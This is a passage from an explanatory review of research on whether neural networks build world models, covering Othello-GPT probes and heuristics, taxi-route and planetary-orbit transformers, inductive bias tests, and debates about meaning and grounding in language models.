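The two studies show that a probe's score depends on what it is trained to predict as well as on the network. The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the colour of the pieces, and the nonlinear probes succeeded partly by doing a calculation of their own. Mitchell and some collaborators later tried to disprove the claims of Nanda's team, and failed.

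A probe's score also needs a suitable baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated that a predictor could get about 80% of squares right if it knew who had placed each disc, and when, but ignored every change of colour. Garg's linear probes for black and white reached only 74%, so their accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of captured discs. The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. This is much stronger evidence that the network computes captures than a comparison with an untrained network, which is a lower baseline.

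### Larger models and chess

Othello-GPT is tiny and was not trained on English. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With all the random games, every model's most probable move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, error rates ranged from 34% to 77%. Models already trained on ordinary language often did worse than models of the same kind without that training.

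Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, and they borrowed a method from translation research. The numbers that represent words form similar patterns in different languages, so a program can match two vocabularies without a dictionary. The researchers searched in the same way for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. They trained a small network to identify which model a set of activations came from, and they trained the map to make the two models' activations indistinguishable. They then refined the map by pairing the closest matches. The method was unsupervised, meaning that it used no information about which activations came from the same position. After the mapping, the similarity between models ranged from 73% to 97%.

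Yuan and Søgaard make a stronger claim in their abstract, that all the models reach up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which means identifying positions on the board without labelled examples. But the similarity scores compare the models with one another, not with a board. Two models could be similar because both represent the position or because both have learned the same heuristics. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. When those games were random, 27% to 38% of the models' top moves were illegal, so high similarity evidently does not require an accurate representation of the board. The models' representations of individual squares are more direct evidence that they represent the board. In the paper's examples, the square most similar to the predicted one was next to it on the board.

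Chess is a useful comparison because the games can come from people, whose skill helps to predict their moves. Random Othello games have no equivalent. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen trained a model on transcripts of human games and found that linear probes could recover both the board and the players' skill.

### A bag of heuristics

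None of these experiments explains how Othello-GPT works out the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the forum LessWrong, examines individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up part of a layer's activations. One neuron near the start of the network follows a rule about four squares in a line. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owned B4 and C4, and the network then needs more layers to arrive at the correct board. The researchers often saw a square's encoded state change back and forth from one layer to the next, as would happen if many unreliable rules were adding up.

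Lin and colleagues found similar rules in how the network works out the legal moves from the board. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Neurons in three of the middle and later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded to how many moves the players had made, which is useful because some moves, such as those to corner squares, are almost never legal early in a game. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network's method is probably "just a bag of independent heuristics", although they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

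*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) made the search systematic by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree, a flowchart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, predicted how strongly the neuron would respond. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in response for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

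They then tested whether these neurons do what the trees describe. For instance, a move to H3 might be legal because of a line of discs along one diagonal. The team switched off the neurons for that diagonal and measured how much the probability of H3 changed. Across all squares, the average drop was 5.7 percentage points when the chosen pattern made the move legal and 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore help the network predict moves that the patterns in their trees make legal, but the network has other ways of finding the same moves. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit the description of local rules.

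The rules in these two studies have different implications for whether the network has a world model. The trees use whether squares are "mine", "yours" or empty, so the neurons they describe respond to the position. Finding such neurons supports the view that the network first works out the board and then uses it. The A4 rule belongs to the earlier step from moves to board, where a patchwork of rules might seem to undermine the claim that the network has a model of the game.

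Nanda and colleagues also compared the layer where the network first encodes the whole board correctly with the layer where it first predicts the right moves. From about move 30, the network increasingly got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, because there are fewer empty squares and each is more likely to be a legal move. Yet changing the encoded board at this stage still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network seems to use the board and simpler rules together.

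### Does a bag of heuristics count as a world model?

For Mitchell, a world model has to capture something causal and abstract about the world, rather than a large set of statistical associations, and it has to be easy to use. She accepts that Othello-GPT's representation of the board is causal, because changing it changes the moves it predicts, but she doubts that it is abstract. If the heuristics account is correct, she says, the network resembles Ptolemy's astronomy more than a clockwork model of the solar system. Ptolemy predicted the motions of the planets by adding circles to circles. The network's rules fit one board and would not carry over easily to a 10-by-10 one. Mitchell suspects that people form more general models because they cannot store so many separate rules.

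Readers of the LessWrong report replied that many local checks may be what one sees when examining the individual steps of an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks the squares in turn, testing each line. The processor running it makes a long series of small comparisons, and only their order shows the overall plan. A network that makes all the comparisons at once has no such order to show it.

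Other readers pointed out that a transformer cannot update the board after each move, as a person would. The finished board for move 29 exists only in the later layers, and the early layers at move 30 cannot use it because they can draw only on the early layers at previous moves. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has only 8 layers. A large collection of approximate rules that correct one another may therefore be close to the best method available to it.

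The replies weaken the argument that many local rules mean no model, but they do not establish that Othello-GPT has a compact one. To make the question precise, one reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If the rule for A4 is the rule for A5 shifted by one square, then hundreds of neurons may amount to one rule applied in hundreds of places. If each rule has its own exceptions, the list cannot be shortened and Mitchell's comparison with Ptolemy fits.

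Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Under the robot vacuum cleaner test, Othello-GPT has a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the board and no equally simple function of the moves does. The "mine" and "yours" probes show that the first condition holds, and their result is strong evidence for the second. The test does not depend on how the network computes the board. However, the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues that proposed the test uses Othello-GPT as an example of mixed behaviour, in which a network has a world model that explains only part of what it does.

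That test also leaves out the rules by which moves change the board. Cao and colleagues looked for traces of these rules by putting illegal moves into games. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could distinguish a move to an occupied square from one that traps nothing or one made out of turn. Another measure used no labels, only how far the activations shifted from one move to the next. In random pairs of one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal move higher 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team did not change the activations to see whether the network uses this information, so the evidence that it represents the rules is weaker than the evidence that it represents the board.

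Researchers also disagree about whether having a world model amounts to understanding. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support the view that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the interventions show Othello-GPT has a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions, but argues that calling this a world model adds no evidence of any wider understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and says that Othello-GPT has some, because it predicts moves from an internal model that tracks the game. He expects such understanding in neural networks to be "fractured", with parts that are each reliable in their own area but are not connected by a few general principles.

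Testing Othello-GPT on a larger board, as in Mitchell's example, would separate these views better than more probing of the original network. But the model's vocabulary has no tokens for the extra squares of a 10-by-10 board, so it would need further training. The result would then depend on how readily the network learns a related task, which is also what an inductive bias test measures.

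## Can a model predict well without learning the structure behind the data?

In some games, a model can predict legal moves well without learning to track the board. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column, so a program that picks columns at random can make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping a record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue that a high share of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model.

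Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered all the rules if it scores perfectly, giving some probability to every legal token and none to any illegal one in every situation. But a model can come very close to a perfect score while missing most of the structure, because two different states often allow the same next moves and only much later allow different ones. A better test therefore has to cover more than the next token. In the tall Connect Four, for example, all boards with at most 500 discs in each column allow the same sequences for the next 500 moves.

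### Taxi routes through Manhattan

To try such tests, the team built a prediction task from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence named an origin and a destination, then listed the turns of a route between them, such as "N", "W" or "SE", and ended with a stop token. The training data included no map or coordinates.

The researchers built three sets of routes. The first had 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million shortest paths on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. They trained transformers on each set, with 89 million weights for the first set and 1.5 billion for the other two.

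All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their most probable next turns were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97% of journeys that were not in its training data.

The team then applied a compression test, which uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones after each. The network generated 30 continuations after the first route, using only turns with a probability above 1%, and the researchers checked whether every turn also met that threshold after the second route. A single exception failed the pair, which is a strict standard. If each turn independently had one chance in a thousand of falling below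 the threshold, a pair with 30 continuations of 60 turns would pass only about 17% of the time.

A companion test for distinction uses pairs of routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal in only one of the two states. The test's recall score is the share of these that the network accepts in that state and rejects in the other. The team also simulated detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

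| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides, 1% random detours | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate 6,400 rides and drew the map those rides implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could, and added a street only when the network made a turn that no real street allowed. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would need flyovers. As a control, the team took valid rides and altered turns at random, about as often as the network made errors. The map drawn from those rides stayed much closer to the real one, so the researchers concluded that the network's errors came from an incoherent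 map and were not just random mistakes.

The control rules out errors scattered at random. But the model might still have learned a good map and sometimes lose track of its position on it, because the wrong turns that result would follow a pattern.

### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in the activations of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits, then subtracted the average over all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction, a list of 1,600 numbers. On new rides, the average nearest to the network's activations identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

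That result adds little, because the probe in the original study had already recovered the taxi's position from this network 99% of the time. The interventions are more informative. In one, called teleportation, the taxi was at intersection X, one move from its destination. The researchers subtracted the direction for X and added the direction for another intersection, T, from which a different turn leads to the same destination. In a sample of 200 such scenes, the network chose the correct turn from T 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. Across the whole map, teleportation worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the intersections they could test.

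A map also has to show how streets connect intersections, so the team tested whether the network had learned this. They inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a turn as input, and measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most. The direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test on ordinary rides, probes predicted where a turn would lead from intersections left out of the probes' training, and were right 89.2% of the time.

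The network keeps a running estimate of its position. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the record of earlier positions in rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of their readout of the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Preserving only the last six positions brought accuracy back to 91.7%. Erasing the earlier turns instead of the positions made almost no difference.

The network chooses among the legal turns using what the team calls a goal compass. Two directions in the activations form a plane, and the angle within that plane gives the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When the researchers set the compass to a bearing they chose, the taxi drove that way. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of the longest journeys that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%. Making legal turns and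 reaching the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Adjusting it shortened the average successful route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length, even though the network had learned only from random walks.

### Why the taxi still leaves the road

The network has to store 4,516 intersection directions in activations with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so some must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The directions overlap much more than they have to, with 90% of the variation among them in only 244 dimensions. On average, an intersection's direction is 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's.

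Suppose the network writes the true intersection into its activations with strength $s$. An intersection whose direction lies at an angle $\theta$ then automatically gets a strength of $s\cos\theta$, so the lead of the true intersection is

$$s\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

At 48 degrees the lead is about a third of $s$, so it falls from about 165 when $s$ is 500 to about 56 when $s$ is 170. When the lead is that small, stray activity in the same dimensions can put the wrong intersection ahead, and the network then favours turns that are legal at that intersection.

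Often this does no harm, because intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to have similar directions. A taxi that briefly mistakes its position therefore usually still makes a legal turn, and the record of recent positions helps it recover. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing.

The harmful mistakes come mostly from situations that were rare in training. Half of the training rides started within nine moves of their destination, while the test rides used to reconstruct the map typically started 32 moves away. Because the network imitates the wandering routes in its training data, it can take 60 moves and still have 20 or more to go. Situations like this made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. In them, the network encodes its position much more weakly.

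The team confirmed the explanation by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The experiment helps explain the failures more than it offers a way to fix them, since the researchers had to supply the true position. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so losing track of position may not explain all the failures.

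Beckmann and colleagues also interpreted the compression test differently. The test was meant to show whether two routes lead to the same internal state, but they found that it mostly measured how hard the rest of the journey was. In all 146 pairs of routes that they inspected, the network placed both routes at the correct intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, in the continuations. When the team kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most four moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

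For the random-walk network, the reconstructed map was misleading, but the warning about fragility was correct. The same method worked less well on the two networks trained on shortest paths, reliably locating the taxi at only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other. Both had a goal compass, which may be nearly enough for taking direct routes. Some of the gap could come from the method, since the original probe had read these networks' positions with over 90% accuracy. But both networks completed almost no rides with heavy adversarial detours, so the original verdict largely holds for them.

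Vafa and colleagues had found that training data had a similar effect in Othello. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still produced valid games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games. Random games include many positions that skilled players avoid.

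### Planets and the inductive bias test

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this history to design a test of whether a model that predicts well has learned something it can apply elsewhere.

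Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. When it predicted positions one step ahead in new systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. They then checked what the network had learned by giving it new tasks with very little data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps between its examples in one way rather than another. A network that has learned the state of a system should fill those gaps according to that state.

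The simplest version of the test uses a game such as Othello. The researchers assign 0 or 1 to each board at random, so two sequences of moves that reach the same board always get the same label. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, record its answers on other sequences, and repeat the process with 100 sets of random labels. No answer on a new board is right or wrong, so the test measures which answers agree. The first score is for respecting state:

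$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \;\big|\; \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\big]$$

The second is for distinguishing state:

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \;\big|\; \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\big]$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are two sequences, $\phi$ gives the state each one leads to, and $\hat m_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on the small dataset $D$. The term in braces is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs and datasets. If two openings reach the same board and 90 of the 100 copies give them the same answer, that pair contributes 0.9 to R-IB. A network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both scores are needed. Even an ideal learner would give different boards matching answers half the time by chance, so the researchers rescale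 the scores to make 1 perfect.

Positions and velocities vary continuously, so for the planets the team used a general version of the test. It measures how similar the network's answers are for two points in an orbit, then compares that with how similar they would be for a learner given the true masses, positions and velocities. The network did poorly, giving different answers for nearly identical states and similar answers for very different ones.

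The team also asked for a quantity that Newton's theory supplies directly, the force on the planet:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between the bodies and $G$ is a constant. After fine-tuning on true forces from thousands of systems, the network predicted forces for others. Symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, then looked for the law behind the predictions. In five samples it found five different laws, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of them did not contain the distance at all. A simple method that was given the true state led to Newton's law every time.

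This comparison is hard on the network because the formula needs the planet's mass, which the network cannot work out from the positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation ignored the pull between planets. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the law was still wrong, with the force proportional to $m_1/e^{r}$. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the five strange formulas show that the force predictions were bad but are weak evidence that the network contained five laws.

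### What the Othello scores mean

On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A network of the same design that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, learning to predict 20 million games did not make the transformer more likely to use the board on new tasks.

In the same study, however, pretraining clearly helped the transformer with new tasks about the board. The team fine-tuned both the pretrained and the untrained network on questions with far less arbitrary answers. On whether black or white has more discs, the pretrained transformer was correct 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. On whether black has more discs in the top half or the bottom half, the scores were 96.5% and 85.5%. Across the five types of network in the study, higher scores on the inductive bias test did tend to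 go with better transfer, but the transformer's gains from pretraining did not show up in that test. One reason may be that the test used only openings of up to 10 moves that were rearrangements of one another, and assigned labels with no pattern beyond the identity of the board.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the board, the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the true ones. The inductive bias scores also supported this explanation, since the transformer was less likely to distinguish two boards when they had the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, which could still tell individual intersections apart, so such a grouping does not show that a network lacks the finer state.

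### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to how the original team had set up the task. To turn positions into tokens, that team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers, called an embedding, for every bin. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data how the bins are ordered in space.

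The network learned this order only roughly. The best linear readout of position from the trained embeddings had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The network needs good positions to compute the distances required to calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues concede that the network might store positions nonlinearly. Later layers could also hold a better map than the embeddings, and the accurate predictions suggest that the network recovers fine positions somewhere.

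They studied the effect of the bins with small networks that predicted simple sine waves. For $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes the map part of the input. The original team had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

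Even so, it did not compute forces well. When the network could see 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.998, but the force only with about 0.9. When it could see only the last two positions, the results reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method. With a short time $\Delta t$ between observations,

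$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $\vec r_t$ is the position at step $t$ and $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions give the velocity, and gravity bends the path. A longer history allows the network to fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as Kepler would have done.

The network with the long history also predicted better, because averaging over many points makes the fitted ellipse less sensitive to error. Training for low loss therefore did not favor learning forces. The network had learned a real structure behind the data, but one that works only for orbits. To get a network to learn the more general structure, the researchers had to remove information that helped it predict.

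The reply leaves some of the original question open. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the pull of gravity depended only on the planet's position, whereas the earlier network had to handle suns of different masses. They also didn't intervene on the network to check that it used the forces it encoded. Vafa and colleagues point out that another, earlier network had recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but only after its designers built his laws of motion into it.

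### What each kind of test can establish

Tests of outputs work on any model, including those whose weights are secret, and they reveal failures that matter to users. They are much less reliable as evidence of what causes those failures, and a good score can mislead as easily as a bad one. Early in the training of a smaller taxi network, only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets, but it scored 0.40 on compression because it gave the same bad continuations after both routes being compared. By the end of training, 95% of its rides stayed on real streets, but its compression score had risen only to 0.48.

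Probes can show whether a network lacks a map or has one but uses it badly. But the best direction for reading a fact is not always the best one for changing it. In the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified intersections better than the averaged directions did (92% vs. 54%), but the averaged directions worked better for teleporting the taxi (36% vs. 21%).

Interventions can show that a network uses what it encodes, as they did for Othello-GPT, but a failed intervention is harder to interpret because it may have put the network in a state it never meets in practice. As the smaller taxi network trained, inserting an intersection and a turn produced the correct next intersection less often, with top-five accuracy falling from 59% to 32%, even though probes found that the network's knowledge of the streets was improving. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network had come to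 rely on several past positions, while the intervention supplied only one. They therefore treat success on this test as evidence that the network has learned the streets, but consider failure inconclusive.

People usually hope a world model will help with tasks that nobody anticipated, and tests of adaptation come closest to measuring this. These tests also do not depend on how a network encodes its state, so it does not matter whether an Othello network represents a disc as "black" or as "mine", a distinction that misled the early probes. But fine-tuning changes the network, and the result depends partly on how easily the new training can use what the network has already learned. The researcher must also propose a particular world model in advance. If a network had learned Kepler's ellipses, it would fail a test for Newton's forces, and we could not tell from the score alone what it had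 learned instead.

### From small models to language models

Press coverage often treated the orbit study as a conclusion about language models. MIT's article about it was titled *Can large language models figure out the real world?* The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* concluded that AI models were not ready to make scientific discoveries. However, it also noted that the study's main network was about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models of the time, and that a larger one might succeed where it failed.

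The difference in training data between the orbit network and a language model probably matters more than the difference in size. The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, so it would have had to infer Newton's law from them. A language model's training text includes the law, along with explanations and worked examples. The orbit network therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model can apply this material.

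The taxi models trained on shortest paths show that a network can predict the next token almost perfectly and still fail when the task changes slightly. The model trained on random walks shows that a network can produce bad outputs despite having a good internal map. These small networks help clarify what prediction guarantees, but they don't show how often either problem occurs in language models. The effect of training data may carry over better, since it appeared in both the taxi and Othello experiments. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) benchmarked larger networks built for physics and found that their ability to generalise also depended heavily on the training data, as well as on the size and design of the network.

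Both studies led by Vafa included a small test of language models. In the first study, the models solved puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 got every puzzle right when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. The compression test gave each model two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and checked whether it accepted the same further clues after each set. GPT-4 scored 0.21, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. As with the taxis, a model could get such a score because it has no consistent picture of the seats or because it sometimes makes mistakes in using one.

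In the second study, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Their answers were mostly poor. In the 2025 preprint of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the formulas that best fitted the answers of o3 and Gemini made the force proportional to one of the masses and did not include distance. But the prompt did not give the masses, and it called the numbers "outcomes" without mentioning force. The models could have known Newton's law without realising that the question was about gravity.

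## What do language models learn about the physical world from text?

Unlike the networks that predicted orbits, a language model can draw on written accounts of the physical world, such as travel guides, repair manuals and accident reports. But a model trained only on text never sees or handles the things the text describes. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that such a model cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is.

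### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning links form to something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. They write it as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intents, and each pair in $M$ matches an expression with an intent that it can convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Text supplies only the expressions, so on this view a learner has nothing from which to work out $M$.

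Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only repeat praise that B has used before. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear request.

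The story makes a prediction about ability, but the argument behind it mostly concerns a definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, by this definition, a translation system could build a rich internal model of the world from language alone, use it to translate every sentence, and still involve no meaning. Bender and Koller considered what would follow if systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as those trained on paired translations. They wrote that this might seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could also conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Because their claim allows this second conclusion, no test of ability can settle it.

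Other critics reject the definition. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, so meaning must involve more than reference. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) argues on such grounds that models may already have some key aspects of meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether a model's representations have meaning depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning is only reference, the representations are meaningless unless text somehow supplies the reference indirectly. If meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object, the representations can carry some meaning.

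The prediction about ability now looks wrong, since current chatbots give usable advice about both catapults and bears. But these chatbots are imperfect counterexamples, because developers train most of them on images and human feedback as well as text, and Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form. Bender and Koller also concede that public computer code contains unit tests, short programs that state what another program should return for a given input. They say that a learner could learn the meaning of code from such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But training to predict the next token may be enough, because the best way to predict the expected value in a test is to work out what the program does.

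### Matching words to pictures without captions

In a narrower example that is easier to test, Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They consider the test "patently unfair" because nothing in the training data links the word "dog" to any part of a photograph.

There may be an indirect link. Text and photographs come from the same world, so the relations among words may resemble the relations among pictures. In both, cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used this to match categories of image to their names. They took a vision model and a language model that other researchers had trained separately, and averaged each model's activations for every category. This gave one table of similarities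 among the image categories, $X$, and another among the names, $Y$. They then looked for the pairing $\pi$ that made the tables agree best:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} l\big(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)$$

where $l$ measures the disagreement between two entries. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million pairings. With DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, the best pairing got 80% of the names right on one set of ten categories and 100% on another, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell as the number of categories grew, even though the team had picked larger sets that they already knew to be well matched. Some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no obvious picture to match.

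In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) matched individual images and captions instead of categories. None of the captions used for fitting belonged to any of the images. Their program grouped each collection into 30 clusters, matched the clusters by their relative positions, and used the match to find a rotation from one model's activations to the other's. After the rotation, an average of 15.4% of the candidates were closer to an item than its true partner was, compared with 50% for random guessing. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, the figure is 0.06%. On a test with 100 categories, the method's top five guesses included the right label 26.5% of the time, about five times the rate for random guessing.

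A month later, *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) pooled several vision models and several language models before looking for the match. The average error fell from 14.6% to 1.0%. Matching one pair of models at a time had failed in 68 of 105 attempts, while the pooled method worked for every pair.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) treats alignment between text and image models as a reply to the octopus thought experiment, because it suggests that statistics of text contain an implicit link to the things described. The matching results support a version of this, since text narrows down which words go with which pictures. Form therefore contains some information about reference. But in these experiments a separate program did the matching using the activations of a vision model, whereas the octopus has no access to images. *Can structural correspondences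 ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines the remaining philosophical question of whether shared structure is enough to make a model's internal states about the world and not merely about text.

Next-token prediction also seems to be a slow way of learning this structure. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) compared it with training a network to produce similar activations for two descriptions of the same scene. This network can ignore wording because the two descriptions are worded differently. A next-token predictor learns from single documents, where the wording of the start helps predict the continuation. On the same texts, training on paired descriptions needed 42 times fewer samples to reach the same agreement with DINOv2, measured by how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours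 the two models had in common. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, shared about 1.5 of the ten, while the best network trained on paired descriptions shared 1.8 with only 109 million weights. However, this method requires knowing which descriptions belong to the same scene, and ordinary text doesn't include that information.

### Place and time inside Llama 2

If text carries a rough picture of the world, we should be able to find one inside a language model trained only on text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map. They gave the base Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. With the largest model, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 on places not used to train them.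 Probes for the year in which a historical figure died reached 0.84. Larger models gave better results, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Results were weakest for locations within New York City, at 0.36, probably because text seldom mentions most of them.

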